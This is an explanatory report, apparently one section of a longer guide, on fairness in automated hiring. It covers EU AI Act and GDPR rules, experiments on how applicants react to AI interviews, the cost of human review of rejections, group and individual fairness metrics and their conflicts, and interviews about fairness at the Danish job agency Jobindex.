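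Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article containing the ban does not mention recruitment. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "workplace" as covering everything from recruitment to dismissal, and apply the ban to employers who use such a system as well as to its makers. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently, but a team would be unwise to rely on that.

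The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says include facial expressions, posture and typing patterns. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists inferring emotions from written text as a use outside the ban. The ban therefore prohibits a tool from inferring a lack of enthusiasm from an applicant's voice, but not from a transcript. The applicant loses the same control either way, so a team that cares about dignity should rule out both. CMS also notes that call centres may use voice recognition to track their customers' emotions, so a vendor can lawfully sell a product that an employer may not use in interviews.

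The ban does not cover personality scores as such. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, point to a general lack of regulation on threats to autonomy. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system the AI Act permits may still break other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is doubtful when people may not get the job if they refuse. An employer that relies on the contract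 or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated screening to reach a shortlist. They also wrote that adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could well apply to a match score that recruiters nearly always follow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a team should check the version in force.

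Article 88 lets member states adopt more specific rules on data about employees and applicants, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must include suitable and specific measures to safeguard people's "human dignity, legitimate interests and fundamental rights". Dignity thus appears in an operative article, not just in a recital. The duty falls on those who make the national rules, and their measures can differ, so a team that recruits in Denmark and Germany has to look up both countries' rules.

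Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk hiring tools apply, employers will also have to tell applicants that such a tool helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in it.

### How applicants react to automated assessment

Many people assume that applicants find automated assessment degrading, and older experiments support this. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which online participants imagined applying for a job. In the first, 249 people read that a manager, an algorithm, or a manager with an algorithm's help would screen the CVs, then rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.95 for the manager alone, 4.97 for the manager with an algorithm and 3.79 for the algorithm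 alone.

In the second study, 272 people also learned whether they had made the shortlist. People shortlisted by the algorithm gave an average fairness rating of 5.11, compared with 7.30 for those shortlisted by the manager. People shortlisted by the algorithm did not give significantly higher ratings than those rejected by the manager. Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to miss what is unique about them.

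Real applicants reacted differently in a much larger experiment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

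| Outcome | AI interview | Human interview |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The AI interviews thus led to about ten more offers per 1,000 applications. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. In a survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview as similarly fair but found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6% in the human group. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

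The 78% is weaker evidence of a preference for AI than it looks. Applicants could interview with the AI immediately but had to wait for a recruiter. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% of those with a choice still picked it, which suggests that convenience mattered a great deal. However, only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. Also, 5% of applicants risked losing the job by ending the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

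Telling applicants that a human would decide, as the voice agent did, does not seem enough to explain why the two sets of results differ. In the earlier study, the manager with an algorithm's help scored only 4.97, even though a human decided there as well. People may react worse to imagining an unknown algorithm that sorts CVs than to talking to a polite one that asks sensible questions. The studies also differ in country, year and stage of hiring, so nobody can tell from them how much each difference matters.

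Newer evidence suggests that the format of an interview can matter more than who assesses it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% continued. With a live online interview, 68% did. When they had to record answers with nobody on the other end, only 40% continued, and women were 5 percentage points less likely to do so than men. Telling people that AI instead of a human would assess the recording lowered completion by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. (Only 94 people were in the live group, so its figure is the least certain.)

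In a separate experiment with 606 people, Avery and colleagues found that participants considered one-way recordings less fair and expected more competition. Applicants recording their answers also have nobody to ask what a question means, and they may suspect that they are spending more time on the employer than the employer is spending on them. Neither problem goes away if a human watches the recording later.

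A team can't tell from its own records why applicants drop out. *Better Together* (2025), another study of AI interviews, found that CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Applicants may have found another job, lost interest or felt insulted, so the team will have to ask them.

### Whether dignity requires a human

Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that an interview with software is in itself an affront to dignity. But they do not show that it is acceptable for software to take over the whole process. Jabarian and Henkel left the decisions to humans, and Avery and colleagues measured whether people would continue, not how they would feel about a rejection.

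The better arguments for involving a human are about the decision. A person can listen to a reason that nobody anticipated, depart from a rule because of it and answer for the result. An applicant who left school at 16 to look after two younger brothers may need that. But human assessors also have faults that bear on respect. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and that an applicant's first answer influenced the marks for later ones. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be doing well in the labour market a year later. If respect includes judging people accurately on what they can do, an applicant could reasonably prefer the software.

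Applicants should know when they are talking to software and be able to choose a person without waiting much longer. If they are rejected, someone with the power to change the decision should consider what they say about it. These requirements are more defensible than requiring a human at every step, which would be a mistake. The waiting time matters because someone with rent to pay can hardly choose to wait three weeks for a person when the software can interview them today.

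### The cost of reviewing rejections

"A human reviews rejections" can mean that someone reads every application or that someone reads only the appeals. Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications and the tool rejects 18,000. Reading all 20,000 at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If 4% of the rejected applicants appeal, reviewing the 720 appeals at 15 minutes each takes 180 hours. Reviewing appeals would take longer than reading every application only if more than 4,000 people appealed, or about 22% of those rejected.

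Suppose that 900 of the rejections, or 5%, are wrong. A reader with three minutes might catch half of these errors. Wrongly rejected applicants might appeal more often than others, but if 10% of them appeal, even a perfect appeal process would correct only 90 errors.

| Version | Hours | Wrong rejections corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads every application | 1,000 | 450 | 2.2 |
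| Someone reads the appeals | 180 | 90 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, the cost per correction is nearly the same, and full review costs more mainly because it corrects five times as many errors. Full review protects people who don't appeal because they lack the time or confidence, or assume the tool was right. Appeals protect the applicant's chance to answer. With fifteen minutes and a letter from the applicant, a reviewer can find a mistake that no one would find from the file alone, such as a certificate that the tool attached to the wrong person.

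The two versions also differ under Article 22. If the tool rejects an application before anyone reads it, the decision is solely automated and the employer needs one of the exceptions. Proper human review before the rejection avoids that requirement.

An employer that can't afford 1,000 hours could handle appeals and also check a random sample of 1,000 rejections for 15 minutes each, which brings the total to 430 hours. The sample would contain about 50 errors. If 30 of them turned out to have the same cause, such as a date format that the tool misreads, the team could fix it and run all 18,000 rejected applications again. That would help people who never appealed. (These times assume written applications. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led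 ones.)

Either version can exist in name only. In the Diallo case, the manager could neither explain the automated dismissal nor stop it. Other reviewers can reverse a decision but see only a score, or have so many cases that they approve whatever the tool recommends. Applicants may not notice that a review is ineffective. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved people's reactions to the organisation. An employer might gain some of the same goodwill even if its reviewers never change a decision, so applicants' satisfaction doesn't show that the review works.

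The logs provide a better check. If reviewers went through 20,000 applications in 56 hours, they spent about ten seconds on each. A reversal rate close to zero is also suspicious, but a minimum rate would be a bad requirement because reviewers could meet it by reversing decisions at random. A requirement to catch planted errors is harder to game. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would find about 20 of the 40 in the table above, well short of the required 36. An employer that adopted this requirement would probably discover that three minutes per application is too little, and that proper review takes more than 1,000 hours.

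## Stating fairness as a measurable quantity

An employer could explain every rejection, answer every appeal and still use a tool that misses qualified people more often in one group than in another. To notice this, a team has to compare groups, and the result depends on what the team counts.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Of these, 50 in A and 25 in B are qualified. In each group, a tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 12% of the unqualified ones.

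| | A: shortlisted | A: rejected | B: shortlisted | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Unqualified | 6 | 44 | 9 | 66 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 29 | 71 |

Group fairness means that some rate should be equal across groups. Whether this tool is fair depends on which rate is compared. In the table, P means the probability, or the share of people.

| Definition | Rate that must be equal | A | B |
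|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(shortlisted) | 46% | 29% |
| Equal opportunity | P(shortlisted, given qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false-positive rates | P(shortlisted, given unqualified) | 12% | 12% |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified, given shortlisted) | 87% | 69% |

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 0.29 / 0.46 = 0.63, well below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule. A team could also report the difference, 17 percentage points. But Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues warn in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that differences hide large disparities when selection rates are low. If an employer invites 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one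 percentage point, but people in the first group are twice as likely to be invited.

The moral claim is that belonging to B should not lower anyone's chance of an interview. A campaigner for B might add that the gap in qualifications comes from worse schools, or that the employer's idea of "qualified" is suspect. The employer would reply that A has twice as many people who can do the job.

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise between these positions. It requires equal selection rates among people who share a stated condition *x*:

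P(shortlisted, given *x* and A) = P(shortlisted, given *x* and B)

Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 60 people in A and 40 in B hold. If the tool shortlists 45 and 28 of them, the rates are 75% and 70%, and the ratio rises to 0.93. (The shortlist also includes one unlicensed person from each group, too few to compare.) An employer could accept this definition because it allows selection by the requirements of the job, and a licensed applicant from B could accept it too. But the result depends heavily on the condition chosen. At a firm that rarely hired from B, the condition "has worked here before" could make almost any gap disappear.

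### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity requires the tool to select qualified people at the same rate in each group. This is conditional demographic parity with "qualified" as the condition, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) use it in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* to study gender at Jobindex. A qualified applicant would say, "I can do the job, so my group should not affect my chances." The tool in the example meets this requirement, although it fails to select ten qualified people in A and five in B.

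Equal false-positive rates require the tool to pass unqualified people at the same rate across groups. In hiring, a false positive usually benefits the applicant, so the people most likely to complain about unequal rates are qualified applicants who lost a place to someone unqualified. If a tool flags applicants as likely thieves, a false positive harms the honest person it flags, who would then be the one to complain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar contrast between detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, and screening tests that lead only to a second look, where missed cases may matter more.

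### What a place on the shortlist means

Predictive parity requires that the same share of the people selected from each group be qualified. This is the recruiter's claim, since a recruiter should be able to rely on the shortlist equally for every group. In the example, a recruiter who interviews everyone on the shortlist will find that 6 of the 46 people from A cannot do the job, compared with 9 of the 29 from B. The recruiter may then doubt everyone from B, including the 20 who are qualified.

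### Similar people, similar decisions

Because these rates are averages, a tool can satisfy them and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) expresses it as a limit:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is how much applicants *x* and *y* differ in ways that matter for the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. *M* gives each applicant's chances of each decision, and *D* is the distance between those chances. If two welders differ by 0.05, their chances of making the shortlist may differ by at most five percentage points.

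Requiring similar applicants to have similar chances rules out an ordinary cutoff. If the tool shortlists everyone with at least 60 points, an applicant with 60 is certain to get through and one with 59 is certain not to. To comply, the tool would have to choose randomly among applicants near the cutoff, with odds that rise gradually with the score. Few employers would want to explain this to a rejected applicant, though it is arguably more honest than treating a one-point difference as meaningful.

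Applicants who compare themselves with a similar person who got an interview are appealing to individual fairness. Kaya and Bogers use their research interviews to derive a version that says all qualified candidates for a job should have the same probability of reaching the recruiter, whatever their age, gender or other sensitive attributes. The example's tool fails this version if it always picks the same 40 of A's 50 qualified applicants, even though its group rates are equal.

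Individual fairness requires deciding who is similar, which is difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the principle to a hiring dataset, measuring the distance between two people partly by dividing the difference in their experience by the largest such difference in the data. If experience varies by up to 20 years, a one-year difference counts as 0.05. Somebody still has to decide whether a year in a care home equals a year in a hospital. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) considers having an outside body set the distance or asking a human arbiter. Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee demographic parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* proves that it does so only when the groups as a whole are close by the same measure of distance, and groups A and B are not.

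### Measures for ranked lists

Because recruiters tend to read from the top, a team also needs measures that depend on rank. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe one that they used at the job network LinkedIn:

skew@*k* = ln(group's share of the top *k* / group's desired share)

A skew of zero means that the group has its desired share, and a negative skew means that it has less. In the example, B has 29 of 75 places, or 38.7%. If its desired share is its share of applicants (50%), the skew is −0.26. If it is B's share of qualified applicants (one third), the skew is +0.15. The same list therefore has too few or too many people from B, depending on the target. Skew also depends on *k*. If only two of the top ten come from B, skew@10 is −0.51 even against the lower target. Skew is based on the claim that a list should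 represent the pool it came from. An agency might make this claim to show clients that its lists are balanced.

With several groups, Geyik and colleagues report the lowest and highest skew. They also combine every position into one figure, called NDKL, which gives more weight to the top of the list. It is harder to interpret because it can be the same whether men or women are missing. (Anyone checking code against their worked example should know that the printed skew of −0.3 uses a base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm in their definition gives −0.69.)

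Exposure is the attention an item gets from its position in a ranking. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) weights position *j* by 1/log(1 + *j*). With base-2 logarithms, the top position counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the sixth as 0.36. In a hypothetical example, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 are ranked above three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. On average, the women are 96% as relevant as the men but get only 55% as much exposure.

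One remedy is to give both groups the same average exposure, however relevant they are. Another is to make exposure proportional to merit:

Exposure(A) / Merit(A) = Exposure(B) / Merit(B)

A candidate who narrowly missed the top of the list would probably argue for the proportional version. In a version of the example with almost the same scores, giving the groups equal exposure reduced the ranking's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. The reduction would be much larger if the groups differed greatly in relevance.

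Singh and Joachims achieve this by showing different orders at random, so exposure is fair on average over many viewings. But if a recruiter opens the list only once, someone is still ranked sixth. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes a measure that compares each person's total exposure with their total relevance over a series of rankings. On a job portal, someone ranked too low for one vacancy could be ranked higher for the next, but that doesn't help much if they wanted the first job. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, found no consensus on how to define exposure or on whether merit should count. A team therefore has to specify the weights in its requirement, ideally based on how far down the list its own recruiters read.

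Coverage is the number of people whom the system recommends at least once, divided by the number available. For the single vacancy in the example, coverage is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%. Coverage matters more over a year, because someone who joined a CV database can fairly object if no recruiter ever sees their CV. A person who appeared once in fortieth place adds as much to coverage as one who tops every list, so Kaya and Bogers also suggest the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few people get nearly everything.

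### Parity between employers

Employers can also have a claim to equal treatment. From their interviews, Kaya and Bogers derive the principle that companies with similar vacancies should have the same probability of getting qualified candidates, regardless of size or popularity. They suggest comparing the average number of candidates whom recruiters contact for companies of different sizes:

gap = |average for large companies − average for small companies|

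If recruiters contact 24 people per vacancy for large companies and 18 for small ones, the gap is six people per vacancy. A small company that pays the same fee would object, and so would a salesperson who has to keep it as a client.

The number of people an agency contacts for a company is a rough measure of how well it serves that company. An agency could close the gap by contacting six unsuitable people for every small company, so a team should count qualified candidates. The team also has to compare similar jobs, but a recruitment manager at Jobindex pointed out that small companies may use different job titles for the same position.

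### Why the definitions conflict

A team might hope to repair the example's impact ratio while keeping its equal error rates. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified:

selection rate = false-positive rate + base rate × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people the tool selects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. If these rates are 80% and 12% for both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times the gap between 80% and 12%. That is 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17, the 17 points in the example. While the error rates stay equal across groups, the team can close this gap only if the base rates become equal or the tool selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones, as random selection would.

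Predictive parity creates a further conflict, which came to light in a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

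FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified (or, for COMPAS, who reoffend). In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, FPR and TPR can't both be equal across the two groups if PPV is the same for both.

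The equation also shows how raising the tool's PPV for B would affect other fairness measures in the hiring example. If the tool still finds 80% of B's qualified applicants, it must pass 3 unqualified people from B instead of 9 to reach a PPV of 87%. B's false-positive rate then falls to 4%, so unqualified people in A are three times as likely to get an interview as those in B, and the impact ratio gets worse.

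| Version of the tool | Shortlisted, A / B | True-positive rate, A / B | False-positive rate, A / B | Qualified share of shortlist, A / B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 46 / 29 | 80% / 80% | 12% / 12% | 87% / 69% | 0.63 |
| Predictive parity and equal opportunity | 46 / 23 | 80% / 80% | 12% / 4% | 87% / 87% | 0.50 |
| Predictive parity and demographic parity | 23 / 23 | 40% / 80% | 6% / 4% | 87% / 87% | 1.00 |

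The last row follows a rule in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). Predictive parity and demographic parity can both hold if the groups' true-positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. Group A has twice group B's base rate, so the tool can select only half as large a share of A's qualified applicants as of B's. It rejects 30 qualified applicants from A and 5 from B.

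Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

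All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The example shows why. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages are 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. Let qualified people average *x* and unqualified people average *y* in both groups. Then:

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.25*x* + 0.75*y* = 0.25

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that the tool identifies with certainty who is qualified. Otherwise, calibrated scores have to reflect how common qualified people are in each group, so the scores of doubtful cases can't average out the same way in A and B.

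The theorem assumes that each person either is or is not qualified and that the scores are meant as probabilities. It applies however the scores are produced, whether by a panel of recruiters or by software. Moving a shared cutoff does not equalise the error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer missed cases. Separate cutoffs could equalise the error rates, but then the same score would lead to different decisions in different groups.

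### What near-equality still allows

Teams don't need rates that match exactly across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but these requirements can be loose enough to be useful in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated that if a team accepts gaps of up to five percentage points in false-positive rates, false-negative rates and PPV, many combinations of these rates are possible as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

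Although the example's base rates differ by 25 points, a more accurate tool could keep the gaps in true-positive rate, false-positive rate and PPV below five points. Suppose it shortlists 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from A, and 21 qualified and 4 unqualified people from B. The true-positive rates are then 80% and 84%, the false-positive rates 10% and 5.3%, and the PPVs 89% and 84%. But the team would first have to build this tool, which makes 23 mistakes instead of 30, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.56.

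A shorter list makes the five-point tolerance easier to meet because the tool can select only the applicants it rates most likely to be qualified. If it lists 20 qualified and 2 unqualified people from A, and 10 qualified and 1 unqualified from B, the true-positive rates and PPVs are equal. The false-positive rates, 4% and 1.3%, are within the tolerance even though one is three times the other. This list also leaves out 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, so a team should check the ratios and what the tool misses before accepting "within five points".

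Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists that met all three conditions. In employment data from New York, where the base rates for men and women differed by about 4 points, such lists existed at every length they tested. In results from a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points, they found none. The search used known outcomes, so it can show that a fair list existed, but not that a tool could have found it in advance. Teams that check subgroups such as older women and younger men will usually find the three conditions harder to meet, since base rates differ at least as much between such subgroups as between the larger groups. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adjusts a model's output to come as close as possible to meeting three definitions of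 fairness at once. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced performance only slightly.

Testing a tool against more definitions of fairness does not prove that it is fair. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. This is a good reason not to issue certificates of fairness. The result is less worrying for a team with specific requirements, because any difference between groups counts as a possible violation under the theorem, and the remaining difference may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

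### Who counts as qualified

All these calculations assumed that 50 people in A and 25 in B were qualified. In practice, "qualified" is measured by a proxy, often past recruiters' ratings, earlier hiring decisions or supervisors' reviews. Fabris and colleagues warn that errors in such records vary between groups and reflect the biases of the people who made them.

Suppose past recruiters underrated people from B, and 25 of the 75 applicants in B labelled "unqualified" could do the job. The tool learned from those recruiters, so it passes 12% of these 25 people, or 3 of them, the same rate as for others labelled unqualified. B then has 50 qualified applicants, and the tool passes 23 of them.

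| | A | B, by the label | B, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 40 | 20 | 23 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 46% |

The team's report would show perfect equal opportunity while the tool missed more than half of the qualified people in B. The true base rates are equal, so the conflict between definitions that the team had accepted as unavoidable came from its own records. Only the impact ratio of 0.63 would have been a sign of the problem, because demographic parity does not use the label.

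Records can also be missing altogether. Kaya and Bogers explain that Jobindex does not know whom companies hire, so it trained its recommender on whether people responded positively or negatively when recruiters contacted them. Over 27 months, 71% of those contacted did not respond. A positive reply indicates interest rather than ability, and people recruiters never contacted can't reply. If recruiters overlook a group, the data will contain few positive replies from its members.

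Equalizing base rates without correcting the labels can make matters worse. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested the common remedy of resampling training data until each group has the same base rate, using a large audit study of age discrimination as a check. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that are comparable except for one trait, so they don't have to rely on anyone's judgement of who was qualified. In some cases, resampling appeared to produce parity by the usual measures, but the audit data showed a disparity of about 10%. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the measured discrimination sometimes changed direction.

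A team that can't run an audit study can have assessors re-rate a random sample of applicants from each group without knowing the original labels or the applicants' groups. In the example, assessors who re-rated 30 of B's "unqualified" applicants would find about ten who could do the job. This works only if the assessors don't share the earlier recruiters' prejudices about, say, which schools are good.

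Even an accurate label can perpetuate earlier exclusion. Kaya and Bogers caution that in historically male-dominated societies, women's experience and education may differ from men's, so conditioning on qualifications can itself be unfair. Suppose a building firm requires five years as a site manager, and firms in the region rarely gave women that job. Few women will have the experience, and new assessors will correctly label the others as lacking it. The firm can then satisfy equal opportunity while hiring almost no women. To find the problem, the team has to ask whether the job needs those five years, or whether someone who ran a hospital's maintenance department could learn the rest in three months.

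## Finding out what applicants, recruiters and employers mean by fair

A team can't calculate whether a site manager needs five years' experience, or whether a shortlist should mirror the pool of qualified people. It can ask the people affected, but their answers depend heavily on how the team asks. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers got two different ideas of fairness from the same people in interviews of 30 to 45 minutes.

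### The Jobindex interviews

The 40 interviews concerned the candidate recommender at Jobindex, where Kaya works. The participants were 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 companies. Agency managers suggested colleagues to interview, and sales representatives suggested companies. The job seekers came from the 246 people who answered a survey of the agency's own panel. Of those respondents, 74 said they had met discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. They most often suspected their age was the cause, followed by their gender.

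The interviewers first asked each person what fairness in hiring meant to them, without offering a definition. Most people talked about how an employer should treat an individual. One recruiter said that origin, age and gender should not matter "if you have the qualifications". Another thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs they would not get an interview for. Two sales managers thought of their customers and wanted small companies to reach the same qualified people as large ones.

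Two scenarios followed. In one, a recruiter searches for a highly paid IT manager, finds only men among the top results and has to scroll to the bottom to find qualified women or non-binary candidates. In the other, a famous company and an unknown start-up advertise similar jobs, and the system suggests more relevant candidates for the famous company. Job seekers discussed two versions of the first scenario, at least one of which concerned a characteristic they had named in the survey. Everyone else discussed both scenarios.

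Six participants, including one recruiter, objected to the list of men. Five others, three of them recruiters, looked for an innocent explanation, such as better qualifications or the recruiter's search terms. None of the recruiters considered whether they would notice such a skewed list on their own, so a team shouldn't rely on recruiters to report one. Discussing the second scenario, a sales manager suspected that recruiters unknowingly work harder for a big brand because they expect more business from it.

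For the last task, participants imagined a recruiter who had a list of 20 qualified candidates from the recommender and any information the recruiter wanted about them. When asked how the recruiter could check whether the list was fair, participants this time talked about groups. One of the recruiters taking part would compare the list with the pool of available candidates, and said that if half the pool were women and 18 of the 20 people listed were women, "then there is a problem".

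The recruiter's instinct is sound, because a system that drew 20 people at random from a large pool that was half women would pick 18 or more women only about once in 5,000 lists. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. If the pool were one-fifth women, about one random list in 14 would contain one woman or none, so a team would have to combine many lists to tell a fault from chance.

Participants described individual fairness when they defined fairness, but moved towards group fairness when they had to check a list. The task probably explains part of this, since a reader can judge the make-up of a list of 20 names but can't see which similar person the system left out. The interviewers may also have contributed. After the opening question, they gave participants their own definition, which concerned systems that perform differently for different groups, and then a scenario that contrasted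 men with women. A team that repeats the exercise could give half the participants the list first and see whether they still begin with individuals.

### From answers to measures

Kaya and Bogers then translated what people said into fairness measures. The table follows their mapping, and the last column gives a question a team would still need to answer before using each measure.

| What participants wanted | Measure | Question for the team |
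|---|---|---|
| All qualified people have the same chance of reaching the recruiter, being contacted or applying | Individual fairness | Who decides which people are qualified and similar? |
| The list reflects the qualified people available | Conditional demographic parity | Did past exclusion shape the qualifications? |
| Good candidates are not stuck at the bottom | Skew and other measures that depend on rank | How far down do recruiters read? |
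| The list contains a mix of people | Diversity across categories such as age or gender | Mixed compared with the pool, or with the team they would join? |
| The system does not keep recommending the same few people | Coverage, or the Gini index | Does one appearance in fortieth place count? |
| Companies with similar jobs have the same chance of getting qualified candidates, whatever their size or popularity | Gap in the average number of candidates contacted for large and small companies | Which jobs are similar? |

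Conditional demographic parity was one of the key measures because it combines the two things participants mentioned most, qualifications and the make-up of the pool. It does not cover everything they wanted. One job seeker pointed out that a fair list of nurses would contain mostly women, since most nurses are women. That list would match the pool but disappoint the four job seekers who asked for diversity. Only one of the 40 participants fully supported equal quotas. One company representative thought quotas were necessary in some fields to make organisations aware of their bias.

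Recruiters have no row in the table, although they are the ones who use the list. No participant defined fairness towards recruiters, but a recruiter could reasonably object to losing a bonus because the recommender works badly for the trades they cover.

The map is a good starting point for another agency, but it can't replace that agency's own interviews. Of the 40 participants, 26 worked for Jobindex, and seven of the nine job seekers were men. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that the job seekers and companies were not diverse enough and that the findings are specific to Denmark and to one agency. They also translated the participants' ideas of fairness into formal measures themselves, so a job seeker who asked for "equal treatment" might not recognise conditional demographic parity as what they meant. The 2025 study did not apply the measures to real recommendations, but Kaya and Bogers began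 to do so for gender in 2026.

### What people mean by "qualified"

Almost everyone at Jobindex agreed that candidates must be qualified, and most wanted this established before considering anything else. They disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included cultural fit, and another included personality. The manager at a 16-person retailer explained fairness as "what is best for the team". Two job seekers explicitly excluded personality.

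Applicants, recruiters and employers could all agree to the requirement "Qualified applicants have the same chance whatever their age" and still disagree about whether a tool meets it, because they may differ on what counts as a qualification. Suppose ten younger and ten older applicants have the licence and experience that a job requires, and the tool shortlists the eight younger and three older ones who the manager decides would fit the team. If fit is a qualification, the tool has selected every qualified person in both groups. If it is not, the tool has selected 80% of the qualified younger applicants and 30% of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.38.

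Kaya and Bogers cite Joona Räsänen and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argue that counting cultural fit as a qualification is a mistake. Representatives of some of the companies said they had regretted hiring people who resembled the existing team. One chief executive admitted to loving cultural fit because "It's so easy", but said that people who add something new, though more challenging, can be good for a workplace.

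Managers sometimes use "fit" to mean a real requirement that nobody has spelled out, such as patience with customers, which an assessor can test. A team can ask everyone it interviews to list the qualifications for one vacancy and say how a stranger could check each one. If no stranger could check "fits in here", the team should not use it to decide who counts as qualified in a fairness test.

### Statements and forced choices

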